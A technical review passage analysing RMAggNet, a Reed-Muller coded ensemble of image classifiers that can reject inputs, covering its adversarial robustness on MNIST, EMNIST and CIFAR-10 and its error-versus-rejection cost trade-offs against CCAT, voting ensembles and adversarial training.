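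The last string shows how correction can produce a wrong label. Suppose the image belongs to A and an attack flips bits 3, 4 and 5, turning 00001111 into 00110111. The new string is three bits from A's codeword but only one bit from B's, 00110011, so at EC 1 the decoder assigns the image to B. At EC 0 it would have rejected the image.

### The number of flips an attacker needs

The rule d ≥ t + s + 1, with t equal to EC, gives the number of flips an attacker needs. The decoder corrects up to EC flips, so a rejection takes at least one more. It never returns a wrong class after d − EC − 1 flips or fewer, so an accepted error also takes at least one more than that:

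flips to force a rejection ≥ EC + 1

flips to force an error ≥ d − EC

The minimum number of flips needed to force an error and the minimum needed to force a rejection always add up to d + 1, so each additional bit of correction makes a rejection one flip harder to force and an error one flip easier. For [16,5,8], an error takes at least 8 flips at EC 0 and a rejection takes at least 1. At EC 3, they take at least 5 and 4. A low EC is therefore the better choice when accepted errors are the main concern, and a high EC is better when the main concern is attacks that stop the system from answering.

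RMAggNet rejects any input with between EC + 1 and d − EC − 1 flipped bits, whichever bits they are. For [16,5,8], this range is 1 to 7 flips at EC 0, but exactly 4 at EC 3. Beyond the range, the result depends on which bits flip. At EC 3, five flips produce a given rival class only if all of them fall among the bits that separate it from the true class. If there are eight such bits, this happens in 56 of the 4,368 ways to flip five bits out of 16. With nine rivals, at most 504 patterns, or about 11.5%, cause an error, and RMAggNet rejects the rest. Five random flips are therefore usually harmless, but an attacker's flips are not random.

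The count of wrong bits includes any mistakes the networks make without an attack. If two bits are already wrong on the clean image, the attacker needs only two more flips to force a rejection at EC 3. If both wrong bits are among those that separate the true class from another class, three more flips can be enough to cause a misclassification.

The code's structure may also make the bits that an attacker wants to flip more likely to flip together. Suppose the codewords for "4" and "9" differ in eight of their sixteen positions. The eight networks for those positions all have to tell a 4 from a 9, among their other tasks, while the other eight give both digits the same label. A perturbation that makes a 4 look more like a 9 therefore pushes exactly the eight bits that the attacker wants to flip. Fentham and colleagues, like the earlier designers, hope that giving the networks different tasks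 will keep the bits from flipping together. That is plausible for perturbations that exploit the quirks of a single network, but less so for changes to the features that distinguish two classes.

### How often a random string gets a class

A classifier should also reject images that contain none of its classes. Suppose such an image produced a uniformly random string, as if each network had tossed a fair coin. A codeword has C(n, i) strings at distance i, so the decoder accepts

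1 + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, EC)

strings for each class. No string counts for two classes, because EC stays within the guaranteed limit. With |C| classes and 2^n possible strings, the chance of acceptance is

|C| · Σ C(n, i) / 2^n, summing over i from 0 to EC

For [16,5,8] at EC 3, the sum is 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 = 697. Ten classes account for 6,970 of the 65,536 strings, or about 10.6%. The table lists this chance alongside the flip counts.

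| Code | EC | Fewest flips for a rejection | Fewest flips for an error | Random strings accepted, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [16,5,8] | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0.015% |
| [16,5,8] | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.26% |
| [16,5,8] | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2.1% |
| [16,5,8] | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10.6% |
| [32,6,16] | 0 | 1 | 16 | below 0.000001% |
| [32,6,16] | 3 | 4 | 13 | 0.0013% |
| [32,6,16] | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1.05% |

The chance of accepting a random string grows in proportion to the number of classes. With EMNIST's 47 classes, the [32,6,16] code at EC 7 would accept about 4.9% of random strings.

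The formula is useful for comparing codes, but it badly underestimates how often a real system will assign a class to nonsense. When Fentham and colleagues gave random noise images to networks trained on MNIST, the 16-bit version at EC 3 accepted 49% of them and the 32-bit version at EC 7 accepted 23%. Trained networks respond similarly to different noise images, so each network probably gives most of them the same bit, and the strings cluster instead of spreading evenly as they would if the bits were coin tosses. If a cluster lies near a codeword, the decoder accepts many of its strings.

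EC affects only the decoder, so the designer can change it without retraining any network. Raising it by one makes the decoder also accept strings one bit further from a codeword. By Chow's rule, this is worthwhile if the share of wrong answers among those strings is below c, the loss from a rejection relative to the loss from an error. On clean digits with 32 networks, the first bit of correction replaced rejections with answers for 11.3% of the images, and nearly all of those answers were right. The seventh bit did so for only 0.33%, and more than a third of those answers were wrong.

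### How many networks and how many classes

The length of a Reed-Muller code is a power of two, so a designer who needs more than 16 networks has to use 32, which doubles the computation for training and for every prediction. Dropping positions from a longer code would give an intermediate length and reduce the minimum distance by at most one per dropped position, but the result would no longer be a Reed-Muller code.

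Doubling the number of networks at r = 1 also doubles d, so the share of networks that an attacker has to fool hardly changes. At the highest EC, the attacker must flip at least 5 of 16 bits (31%) or 9 of 32 (28%) to cause an error, and a quarter of the bits in both cases to cause a rejection. The longer code helps only to the extent that the networks fail independently. If each bit flips independently with a probability of 5%, the chance of too many wrong bits to correct falls from 0.7% with 16 bits to about 0.01% with 32.

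With few classes, the networks cannot all have different tasks. A set of |C| classes can be split into two groups in 2^(|C|−1) − 1 ways, which is 1 for two classes, 3 for three, 7 for four and 15 for five, so sixteen networks can have different tasks only if there are at least six classes. Fentham and colleagues count the groups of a fixed size instead, but a group and its complement define the same task. With two classes, every useful network learns the same distinction, and RMAggNet becomes an ordinary vote among similar networks. A designer could use a shorter code to avoid the repetition, but RMAggNet would then accept more random strings.

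Each class needs its own codeword, so ImageNet's thousand classes require k of at least 10 (2⁹ is only 512). With r = 1, this would require m = 9 and therefore 512 networks. In the conference version of their work, Fentham and colleagues instead propose r = 2 with 32 networks, the [32,16,8] code. This code can correct three errors and would accept 0.128% of random strings. They conclude that scaling to more classes is feasible, though they have not trained such a system.

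That calculation shows only whether there are enough codewords. As few as 5 wrong bits out of 32, or 16% of the networks, could cause an error, about half the share needed with [32,6,16]. Each network would also have a harder task, because it would have to separate around 500 unrelated kinds of object from 500 others. If each bit were right 95% of the time and the mistakes were independent, 93% of clean images would have three wrong bits or fewer and get the right class. If each bit were right only 90% of the time, that share would fall to 60%, and RMAggNet would reject most of the other clean images.

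## What the Reed-Muller network achieved at different attack strengths

RMAggNet's code is guaranteed to correct up to EC wrong bits, but how many bits an attack flips depends on the trained networks. Fentham and colleagues tested RMAggNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 16 networks and an EC of up to 3, and on EMNIST with 32 networks and an EC of up to 7. None of the networks had adversarial training.

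The experiments compared RMAggNet with CCAT and a voting ensemble. The ensemble had as many networks as RMAggNet, but each network in the ensemble learned the full classification task. It returns the most popular class if a large enough share of the networks vote for it, and otherwise rejects the input. At the strictest setting, the vote must be unanimous.

The attacks were PGD, in the L∞ and L2 norms, and the Boundary attack, which needs no gradients. The Boundary attack starts from an image the classifier already misclassifies and moves it towards the original, keeping only changes that leave it misclassified. Fentham and colleagues ran each attack both open-box and as a transfer attack from an ordinary classifier.

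PGD can't work directly on RMAggNet, because turning outputs into bits and looking up the nearest codeword both produce sudden jumps with no useful gradient. Fentham and colleagues therefore replaced the step from bits to class with a neural network that imitates the decoder for the open-box attacks. All the rates under attack are multiples of 0.1%, which suggests about 1,000 images per test, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

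### Clean images

Each cell in this table and the attack tables below gives the correct, rejected and incorrect rates, in percent. The published CIFAR-10 rates for EC 0 add up to 103%, so the table omits them.

| Method | MNIST | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMAggNet, EC 0 | 96.7 / 3.2 / 0.1 | 70.0 / 27.7 / 2.3 | – |
| RMAggNet, EC 1 | 98.4 / 1.5 / 0.1 | 77.2 / 19.6 / 3.2 | 57.9 / 40.1 / 2.0 |
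| RMAggNet, EC 2 | 99.0 / 0.8 / 0.2 | 80.8 / 15.2 / 4.0 | 68.3 / 27.2 / 4.5 |
| RMAggNet, EC 3 | 99.3 / 0.3 / 0.4 | 83.3 / 12.0 / 4.7 | 77.1 / 12.8 / 10.1 |
| RMAggNet, EC 7 | – | 89.2 / 2.1 / 8.7 | – |
| Ensemble, no threshold | 99.3 / 0.0 / 0.7 | 89.8 / 0.0 / 10.2 | 79.3 / 0.0 / 20.7 |
| CCAT, no threshold | 99.5 / 0.0 / 0.5 | 88.7 / 0.0 / 11.3 | 76.4 / 0.0 / 23.6 |

Without error correction (EC), RMAggNet rejects more than a quarter of clean EMNIST images, because it classifies an image only when all 32 networks are right. At the highest EC setting, its accuracy comes within about 2 percentage points of the ensemble's on every dataset.

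RMAggNet does best on clean CIFAR-10 images. RMAggNet at EC 3 and the ensemble with a threshold of half the votes both get 77.1% right, but RMAggNet gets 10.1% wrong and the ensemble 16.1%. At about 68% correct, RMAggNet gets 4.5% wrong, the ensemble 8.6% and CCAT 14.0%. RMAggNet rejects more images than either of the other methods, but the extra rejections mostly replace wrong answers. On MNIST and EMNIST, the three methods differ much less at similar accuracy.

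Fentham and colleagues also tried 32 networks on MNIST. At the highest EC, this raised the correct rate by only 0.2 points and the incorrect rate by 0.1, so they kept 16.

### Digits under attack

The next table gives the results of the open-box L∞ attacks on MNIST.

| Method | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.10 | Budget 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMAggNet, EC 0 | 79.0 / 20.4 / 0.6 | 41.4 / 56.4 / 2.2 | 0.0 / 58.9 / 41.1 |
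| RMAggNet, EC 1 | 90.4 / 8.3 / 1.3 | 74.8 / 21.4 / 3.8 | 0.1 / 35.5 / 64.4 |
| RMAggNet, EC 2 | 94.0 / 4.0 / 2.0 | 84.5 / 10.5 / 5.0 | 0.7 / 20.5 / 78.8 |
| RMAggNet, EC 3 | 95.7 / 1.5 / 2.8 | 89.1 / 3.6 / 7.3 | 2.1 / 9.0 / 88.9 |
| Ensemble, no threshold | 94.8 / 0.0 / 5.2 | 76.9 / 0.0 / 23.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 |
| Ensemble, unanimous | 85.6 / 12.9 / 1.5 | 50.6 / 39.8 / 9.6 | 0.0 / 5.5 / 94.5 |
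| CCAT, no threshold | 44.8 / 0.0 / 55.2 | 16.6 / 0.0 / 83.4 | 0.3 / 0.0 / 99.7 |
| CCAT, threshold 0.3 or more | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 |

Correction is very effective at the two smaller budgets. At 0.10, raising EC from 0 to 3 lowers the rejection rate by 52.8 percentage points, with 47.7 points becoming right answers and 5.1 becoming wrong ones. CCAT rejects all of these digits.

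At 0.30, the same change in EC removes 49.9 points of rejections, and all but 2.1 of those points become wrong answers. Even with correction turned off (EC 0), RMAggNet accepts 41.1% of the digits and gets all of them wrong. CCAT is clearly better here because it rejects everything.

The ensemble without a threshold is nearly as accurate as RMAggNet at an attack strength of 0.05 but 12 points less accurate at 0.10. Its votes are also a poor indicator of strong attacks, because at 0.30 all 16 networks output the same wrong class for 94.5% of the digits.

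### Letters and photographs

On EMNIST, the open-box L∞ attacks gave these results:

| Method | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.10 | Budget 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMAggNet, EC 0 | 28.5 / 67.1 / 4.4 | 2.3 / 92.0 / 5.7 | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 |
| RMAggNet, EC 3 | 68.9 / 22.2 / 8.9 | 41.4 / 41.5 / 17.1 | 0.1 / 87.9 / 12.0 |
| RMAggNet, EC 7 | 80.7 / 3.6 / 15.7 | 62.9 / 8.7 / 28.4 | 0.5 / 39.5 / 60.0 |
| Ensemble, no threshold | 71.7 / 0.0 / 28.3 | 29.4 / 0.0 / 70.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 |
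| Ensemble, unanimous | 31.4 / 60.1 / 8.5 | 3.2 / 73.7 / 23.1 | 0.0 / 4.6 / 95.4 |

CCAT again rejected every attacked image at thresholds of 0.3 and above. Without a threshold, it misclassified them all, even at a budget of 0.05, so its top class does not indicate the correct one here.

At attack strength 0.10 and the highest EC, RMAggNet classifies 62.9% of EMNIST letters correctly, compared with 89.1% of MNIST digits. But it rejects heavy attacks much more reliably on EMNIST. At strength 0.30 and EC 0, it rejects every EMNIST image, whereas on MNIST it accepts 41.1% of images and misclassifies all of them. EMNIST's longer code probably contributes to this, because at EC 0 at least 16 bits must flip to produce an accepted error, compared with 8 for MNIST. The two tests also differ in their classes and network design, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of code length.

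The CIFAR-10 table gives open-box results for one L∞ budget and two L2 budgets.

| Method | L∞ 0.05 | L2 0.30 | L2 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMAggNet, EC 0 | 9.5 / 65.2 / 25.3 | 28.7 / 69.1 / 2.2 | 19.4 / 71.7 / 8.9 |
| RMAggNet, EC 3 | 18.5 / 12.9 / 68.6 | 64.0 / 15.3 / 20.7 | 39.8 / 17.0 / 43.2 |
| Ensemble, no threshold | 1.1 / 0.0 / 98.9 | 54.3 / 0.0 / 45.7 | 26.7 / 0.0 / 73.3 |
| Ensemble, unanimous | 0.2 / 14.8 / 85.0 | 23.1 / 70.2 / 6.7 | 16.2 / 54.7 / 29.1 |
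| CCAT, no threshold | 9.0 / 0.0 / 91.0 | 29.2 / 0.0 / 70.8 | 12.5 / 0.0 / 87.5 |
| CCAT, threshold 0.3 | 0.0 / 99.0 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 92.1 / 7.4 | 0.0 / 97.5 / 2.5 |

An L∞ budget of 0.05 is about 13 steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale, well above the usual 8. Correction mostly fails at this strength. Raising EC from 0 to 3 cuts rejections by 52.3 percentage points, but 43.3 of those points become wrong answers. CCAT gets only 1% wrong because it rejects the rest.

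The L2 budget of 0.30 is far smaller. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each by about 1.4 steps. At this budget, correction turns about two-thirds of the rejections it removes into right answers. RMAggNet at EC 0 also does better than CCAT at 0.9, the strictest CCAT threshold tested. RMAggNet has a slightly lower incorrect rate (2.2% against 2.6%) and gets 28.7% of images right, while CCAT gets none. At L2 0.75, CCAT again has the lower incorrect rate.

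Transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 produced a different ranking. At L∞ 0.05, the ensemble with a threshold of 70% of the votes got 42.3% right and 25.0% wrong. RMAggNet at EC 2 was worse on both counts, with 34.2% right and 26.6% wrong. The ensemble did better even though the substitute classifier had the same architecture and task as its networks, which should have made the attack more damaging to it. Giving each network a different task therefore doesn't always protect better than ordinary voting.

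### Noise and clothing

The MNIST systems accepted far more images of random noise than the random-string formula predicts, as this table shows. The 16-bit code has two measurements, apparently from separately trained systems.

| Code | EC | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| [16,5,8] | 0 | 0.015% | 0.12% and 0.61% |
| [16,5,8] | 1 | 0.26% | 1.4% and 5.0% |
| [16,5,8] | 2 | 2.1% | 8.2% and 17.9% |
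| [16,5,8] | 3 | 10.6% | 32.9% and 48.9% |
| [32,6,16] | 3 | 0.0013% | 0.19% |
| [32,6,16] | 7 | 1.05% | 23.3% |

At the highest EC, the 16-bit systems accepted three to five times as much noise as predicted, and the 32-bit system accepted 22 times as much. The 32-bit system still accepted less noise than the 16-bit systems, but its relative advantage was much smaller than predicted.

Even if each network gives most noise images the same bit, that alone wouldn't explain why every system accepted too many of them. If the networks' fixed bits were independent of each other, the 16 bits would form one random string, with the same 10.6% chance of lying within three bits of a class's codeword.

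A more likely explanation is that the networks tend towards the same class. If a noise image has slightly more in common with an 8 than with other digits, many networks may output the bits of the codeword for 8. Their bits would then be correlated in a way that leads the decoder to accept a meaningless image.

Pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST caused more trouble than noise did. The next table compares the three methods at settings where each classifies about 99.0% of clean digits correctly.

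| Method | Noise accepted | Clothing accepted |
|---|---|---|
| RMAggNet, EC 2 | 8.2% | 25.5% |
| Ensemble, threshold 0.7 | 15.7% | 0.05% |
| CCAT, threshold 0.7 | 0.0% | 0.10% |

RMAggNet assigns a digit to a quarter of the clothing pictures, while the other methods reject nearly all of them. Fentham and colleagues suggest that this is because each network in RMAggNet only sorts digits into two groups. It may rely on simple features that clothing shares with digits, whereas a network trained to identify the digit learns more specific ones.

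### Do the bits fail independently?

The transfer attacks test independence more directly. RMAggNet returns the right class only if at most EC bits are wrong, so comparing the correct rates at successive EC settings shows how many bits were wrong. Under the L∞ transfer attack on MNIST with a budget of 0.10, the correct rates were 80.5%, 88.0%, 91.2% and 93.4% for EC 0 to 3, so 7.5% of images (88.0 − 80.5) had exactly one wrong bit.

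The table compares these shares with those expected if the bits failed independently, with the same failure rate for each bit and the same share of images with no wrong bits.

| Wrong bits out of 16 | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 17.6% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 4 or more | 6.6% | 0.005% |

Errors in four or more bits were over a thousand times as common as they would be if bits failed independently. Allowing some bits to fail more often than others would only lower the rate expected under independence. The errors probably cluster partly because some images, such as badly written digits, are hard for every network, and partly because of the perturbation itself.

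The heavy transfer attack is even clearer evidence that bits flip together. At a budget of 0.30, it turned 43.5% of the digits into images whose predicted string exactly matched a wrong class's codeword. A random 16-bit string would match one about 0.014% of the time. The attacker computed the perturbations on an ordinary classifier, without using the code. Evidently, a change that makes one network classify a 4 as a 9 also changes the answers of many of the networks that separate 4 from 9.

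Training the networks on different tasks did reduce the correlation between them. Under the same attack, all 16 networks in the ensemble agreed on a wrong class for 92.5% of the digits, more than twice RMAggNet's rate at EC 0. The remaining correlation is still far too high for calculations that assume independent bits.

A recent theory explains why correlation of this kind limits what a longer code can do. Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, study codes whose binary classifiers output probabilities disturbed by random noise. They measure how much more often such a code errs than the best possible classifier. If the noise is independent between classifiers, then under certain conditions

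extra error ≤ (M − 1) · e^(−κd)

where M is the number of classes, d is the minimum distance, and κ depends on the amount of noise and on how clear-cut the input is. With ten classes and κ = 0.5, the limit is 16.5% at d = 8 and 0.3% at d = 16, so doubling the length of the code would be very worthwhile.

If the noise instead belongs to the classes, so that it affects all the classifiers that separate one class from another, adding classifiers stops helping beyond a certain point. In one of Kumoi and colleagues' examples, the code performs no better than if its distance were 10, however long it is. Noise that shifts all the classifiers equally is harmless, because it doesn't favour any class.

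Their model doesn't include an attacker, and its decoder uses the classifiers' probabilities instead of counting wrong bits, so the formula doesn't give error rates for RMAggNet. But a perturbation that makes one class resemble another acts much like noise tied to the classes. If so, adding networks would do little to stop it, even though the code's guaranteed distance would grow.

### How strong the attacks were

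An open-box attacker can also use a transfer attack, so a good open-box attack should do at least as much damage as a transfer attack. Fentham and colleagues' open-box PGD sometimes did less. The table shows the share of MNIST digits classified correctly under three attacks with an L2 budget of 3.

| Attack | RMAggNet, EC 0 | RMAggNet, EC 3 | Ensemble, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, open-box | 46.5% | 54.8% | 51.6% |
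| PGD, transfer | 18.0% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Boundary, open-box | 0.7% | 20.0% | 47.3% |

The open-box PGD attack is the weakest of the three against every system in the table. The Boundary attack uses no gradients but does more damage to RMAggNet, reducing the correct rate at EC 3 to 41.6% even with a smaller budget of 2. Fentham and colleagues included this attack to rule out misleading gradients as the only explanation for their results, but the comparison suggests that misleading gradients account for much of RMAggNet's apparent robustness at this budget.

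The stand-in decoder may be one cause, because PGD follows the gradients of an imitation instead of the real decision rule. The open-box attack on the ensemble had a similar limitation, since Fentham and colleagues replaced the vote with an equally weighted combination of the networks' raw scores. They don't report the number of PGD steps or any restarts, so the attacks may also have been too short. Philippon and Gagné avoided a stand-in by giving the classifier itself a smooth decoder, similar to Verma and Swami's.

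The attacks also did not need to produce accepted errors, because an attack that only has to remove the right answer succeeds as soon as RMAggNet rejects the image. With an L2 budget of 3, for example, the Boundary attack made RMAggNet at EC 3 reject 67.7% of the digits and misclassify only 12.3%, while the PGD transfer attack with the same budget caused errors on 47.1%.

This may also explain why some incorrect rates fall as the budget grows. On EMNIST at EC 3, the incorrect rate drops from 17.1% at a budget of 0.10 to 12.0% at 0.30. An attacker with the larger budget could reuse the smaller perturbations, so the true rate at 0.30 must be at least 17.1%. On CIFAR-10 at EC 0 and a budget of 0.30, the open-box attack caused errors on 17.7% of images and the transfer attack on 50.3%.

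The published correct rates, including the 95.7% and 89.1% on lightly perturbed MNIST digits, are therefore upper limits, and the incorrect rates are lower limits. An adaptive attacker would choose a wrong class and push the networks' outputs towards its codeword, as Zhang and colleagues did with earlier codes. The attacker would also know the EC setting and could stop once the string was close enough for the decoder to correct it to the wrong class.

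CCAT's results are too favourable for a similar reason. Its incorrect rate on MNIST was 0% at a budget of 0.30, but Chen and colleagues later measured an error of 16.8% at that budget with attacks designed to cause confident mistakes. Stronger attacks would probably raise the incorrect rates of both methods, but these tests don't show which rate would rise more.

The comparison also lacks an ordinary adversarially trained classifier. CCAT is a poor substitute because it is trained to lose confidence under attack. Mądry and colleagues' single network classified 89.3% of MNIST digits correctly under an open-box L∞ attack with a budget of 0.30. RMAggNet reached about the same accuracy at a budget of 0.10, but only 2.1% at 0.30. On MNIST, adversarial training corrects much larger perturbations than RMAggNet does, and it uses one network instead of 16.

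Adversarial training could be combined with the code by using Philippon and Gagné's method of training each bit's network on perturbations made specifically for it, since each RMAggNet bit has its own network. Their results for a 16-bit code on CIFAR-10 suggest that this would improve correction. It could also make accepted errors rarer, but they couldn't measure this because their decoder couldn't reject inputs.

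As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published work that tests, attacks or extends RMAggNet. Chou and Chen compared their learned codes only with two networks that use no output code. *JMA* (2024) presents a general attack that pushes a network towards a chosen wrong class with a nearly minimal perturbation. It applies to networks that use output codes as well as to ordinary classifiers, so it would be a natural starting point for an adaptive attack on RMAggNet.

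## The defences compared by the cost of errors and rejections

The main defences reject inputs for different reasons and fail under different attacks. The table compares the defences that handle one image at a time, so it leaves out TLDR, which requires retraining for every batch.

| Defence | What triggers a rejection | Weak perturbations | Beyond the design budget | Cost per image | Attacks in the main tests |
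|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a threshold | Low confidence or high entropy | Right on most MNIST digits | Wrong on every MNIST digit at 0.4 | One network | AutoAttack and attacks that raise confidence |
| CCAT | Low confidence | Rejects them, though many are recoverable | Rejects most MNIST digits at 0.4; wrong on most CIFAR-10 images at 16/255 | One network | From standard PGD to adaptive attacks |
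| CPR | A search finds another class nearby | Right on most MNIST digits | About 10% to 13% error on MNIST at 0.4 | Roughly 22 to 62 times one network | Adaptive attacks that force errors or rejections |
| Extra "abstain" class | The abstain output is highest | Right on most MNIST digits | Wrong on every MNIST digit at 0.4 | One network | AutoAttack and an adaptive attack |
| Voting ensemble | Too few networks agree | Right on 95% of MNIST digits at 0.05 and 77% at 0.10 | Wrong on nearly every MNIST digit at 0.30 | 16 or 32 networks | PGD on combined scores, Boundary attack |
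| RMAggNet | No class's codeword within EC bits | At EC 3, right on 96% of MNIST digits at 0.05 and 89% at 0.10 | At EC 3, wrong on 89% of MNIST digits at 0.30 | 16 or 32 networks | PGD through a stand-in decoder, Boundary attack |

Fentham and colleagues did not train the ensemble or RMAggNet against attacks, so neither has a design budget. The table uses their results at 0.30 instead. EV-AT, which Sournac and colleagues designed to add no computation, belongs in the first row.

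### When to reject every attacked input

*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) credits Chow with the first analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections. His rule uses each input's class probabilities to decide whether to reject it. Someone choosing between defences usually has only the correct, rejected and incorrect rates for a group of inputs, but can assess the same trade-off from those rates.

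Suppose a classifier rejects a share r of the attacked inputs and gets a share e wrong. With a loss of 1 for an error and c for a rejection, its average loss is e + rc, while rejecting everything has a loss of c. Rejecting everything is therefore cheaper if c is less than e + rc. Collecting the terms in c gives

c < e / (1 − r)

The right-hand side is the selective error. The table shows the rule applied to RMAggNet at EC 3 under the open-box L∞ attacks on MNIST. The last two columns give the loss per 100 digits at c = 0.2.

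| Budget | Selective error | Rejecting everything is cheaper if an error is worse than | Loss, EC 3 | Loss, rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8% | 35 rejections | 3.1 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 7.6% | 13 rejections | 8.0 | 20 |
| 0.30 | 98% | 1.02 rejections | 90.7 | 20 |

CCAT rejected all of these digits in the same study, so the last column is also its loss. RMAggNet has a much lower loss than CCAT at the two smaller budgets but a much higher one at the largest.

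The attacks on RMAggNet were probably too weak, so its true selective errors are probably higher than these. At c = 0.2, if the rejection rates stayed the same, the incorrect rate could rise from 2.8% to 19.7% at a budget of 0.05, or from 7.3% to 19.3% at 0.10, before rejecting everything had a lower cost. This margin is smaller or absent on harder datasets. At the highest EC, the selective error is 31% for EMNIST letters at a budget of 0.10 and 79% for CIFAR-10 images at 0.05, so rejecting everything already has a lower cost in both cases at c = 0.2.

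The rule compares only two policies, and a third may be better than both. At a budget of 0.10 and c = 0.06, the loss per 100 digits is 6.0 for rejecting everything, 7.5 for EC 3 and 5.1 for EC 1. Choosing the amount of correction therefore requires a separate rule.

### When to correct one more bit

Correcting one more bit lets the system answer some inputs it would otherwise reject. Each of these answers saves the rejection cost c, but each wrong one adds an error cost of 1, so correcting the extra bit is worthwhile if c exceeds the share of these answers that are wrong. The table gives this share for the 32-network system, [32,6,16], on the 10,000 clean MNIST test digits.

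| Bit corrected | Newly accepted digits | Of these, wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,130 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Second | 116 | 4 | 3.4% |
| Third | 65 | 4 | 6.2% |
| Fourth | 42 | 7 | 17% |
| Fifth | 33 | 11 | 33% |
| Sixth | 34 | 8 | 24% |
| Seventh | 33 | 12 | 36% |

The first bit is worth correcting unless an error is more than about a thousand times as bad as a rejection, while the seventh is worth correcting only if an error is less than about three times as bad. EC 4 is the best setting at c = 0.2.

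The share does not rise at every step, so checking one bit at a time can stop too early. At c = 0.3, the fifth bit alone is not worthwhile. The fifth and sixth together add 67 answers, of which 19 (28%) are wrong, so EC 6 has a slightly lower cost than EC 4. The dip at the sixth bit may be due to chance, since it depends on only a few images.

The later bits are less attractive when some images contain no digit, because any answer to such an image is an error. The seventh bit makes the same system accept another 14% of Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures. Of the answers the seventh bit adds, 36% are wrong, and this would rise to about 56% if one image in a hundred were clothing.

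The same calculation also works when the 16-network system is under attack. This table shows the share of newly accepted digits that are wrong under the open-box L∞ attacks.

| Bit corrected | Clean | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.10 | Budget 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.4% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 99.6% |
| Second | 11% | 16% | 11% | 96% |
| Third | 37% | 32% | 33% | 88% |

The first three columns are similar, so a designer who expects only clean and lightly perturbed digits doesn't need to know the proportion of each. At c = 0.2, EC 2 is the best setting for all three. Strong attacks completely change which setting is best, because almost every extra answer is wrong.

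### When the mix of inputs is unknown

A classifier has to use the same setting for clean, lightly perturbed and heavily perturbed images, because there is no way to know in advance which kind it will receive. Suppose that out of every 100 digits, 90 are clean, 9 have a perturbation of up to 0.10 and 1 has a perturbation of up to 0.30. Let c be 0.2 again.

At EC 2, RMAggNet has an average loss of 0.00356 on a clean digit, 0.071 on a weakly attacked one and 0.829 on a strongly attacked one. The total for the 100 digits is

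90 × 0.00356 + 9 × 0.071 + 1 × 0.829 = 1.79

The single strongly attacked digit accounts for almost half of this loss. CCAT with a threshold of 0.7 has a loss of 0.00446 on a clean digit and 0.2 on any attacked one, for a total of 2.40. RMAggNet is therefore the better choice for this mix, but the next table shows how quickly that changes. Every column has 90 clean digits and ten attacked ones, and only the split between weak and strong attacks varies.

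| Setting | 9 weak, 1 strong | 8 weak, 2 strong | 5 weak, 5 strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMAggNet, EC 0 | 2.38 | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| RMAggNet, EC 1 | 1.82 | 2.45 | 4.36 |
| RMAggNet, EC 2 | 1.79 | 2.55 | 4.82 |
| RMAggNet, EC 3 | 2.03 | 2.86 | 5.34 |
| CCAT, threshold 0.7 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

RMAggNet at its best setting has a lower loss than CCAT only when fewer than about one in five attacked digits are strongly perturbed. As strong attacks become more common, the best EC falls from 2 to 1 to 0. CCAT's loss stays the same because CCAT rejects all the attacked digits in this test.

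A higher cost for rejections favours correction. If weak and strong attacks are equally common, RMAggNet has a lower cost than rejecting every attacked digit once c exceeds about 0.48, which means that an error is at most about twice as bad as a rejection.

However, the attacker chooses the mix of perturbation sizes. An attacker who can make perturbations of 0.30 will not stop at 0.10 if larger ones work better, so past proportions are a poor guide. A limit on what the attacker can do is more useful. Fentham and colleagues assume that the attacker wants changes that a person in a hurry would not notice. If that keeps perturbations to 0.10 or less, RMAggNet is the better choice at c = 0.2, but the case for CCAT is much stronger if larger changes can also pass unnoticed.

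If human reviewers have limited time, the number of rejections matters as well as the penalty assigned to each one. In the mix with one strong attack, CCAT rejects 10.6 of every 100 digits and misclassifies 0.3, while RMAggNet at EC 2 rejects 1.9 and misclassifies 1.4.

When the fallback is another classifier instead of a person, c is at least that classifier's error rate on the rejected inputs. If sending every input to the fallback has the lowest cost, the first classifier is unnecessary.

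Some users can't accept any errors, so they can't weigh errors against rejections. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks* describes a similar setting, in which an adversary chooses the inputs one after another and the learner must limit its abstentions without ever misclassifying. The networks compared here don't meet that condition under strong attacks.

### Why the studies disagree about the same budget

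All the losses above for CCAT assume that it never gets an attacked digit wrong. That was true in Fentham and colleagues' test, but not in others. The next table gives the share of MNIST digits that each study counted as errors at an L∞ budget of 0.3. Rejecting an attacked digit did not count as an error.

| Network | Who tested it | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| CCAT, threshold 0.3 or more | Fentham and colleagues | 0% |
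| CCAT | Stutz and colleagues | 7.4% |
| CCAT, under Stutz and colleagues' PGD attack | Chen and colleagues | 11.5% |
| CCAT, under the strongest attack | Chen and colleagues | 16.8% |
| Adversarial training with a threshold | Chen and colleagues | 8.4% |
| Adversarial training without rejection | Chen and colleagues | 15.3% |
| RMAggNet, EC 0 | Fentham and colleagues | 41.1% |
| RMAggNet, EC 3 | Fentham and colleagues | 88.9% |

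The attacks are the main reason that CCAT's error ranges from 0% to 16.8%. Fentham and colleagues used attacks from FoolBox, a software library, without adapting them to CCAT's confidence threshold. The Boundary attack failed on CCAT because it could not find a misclassified image to start from.

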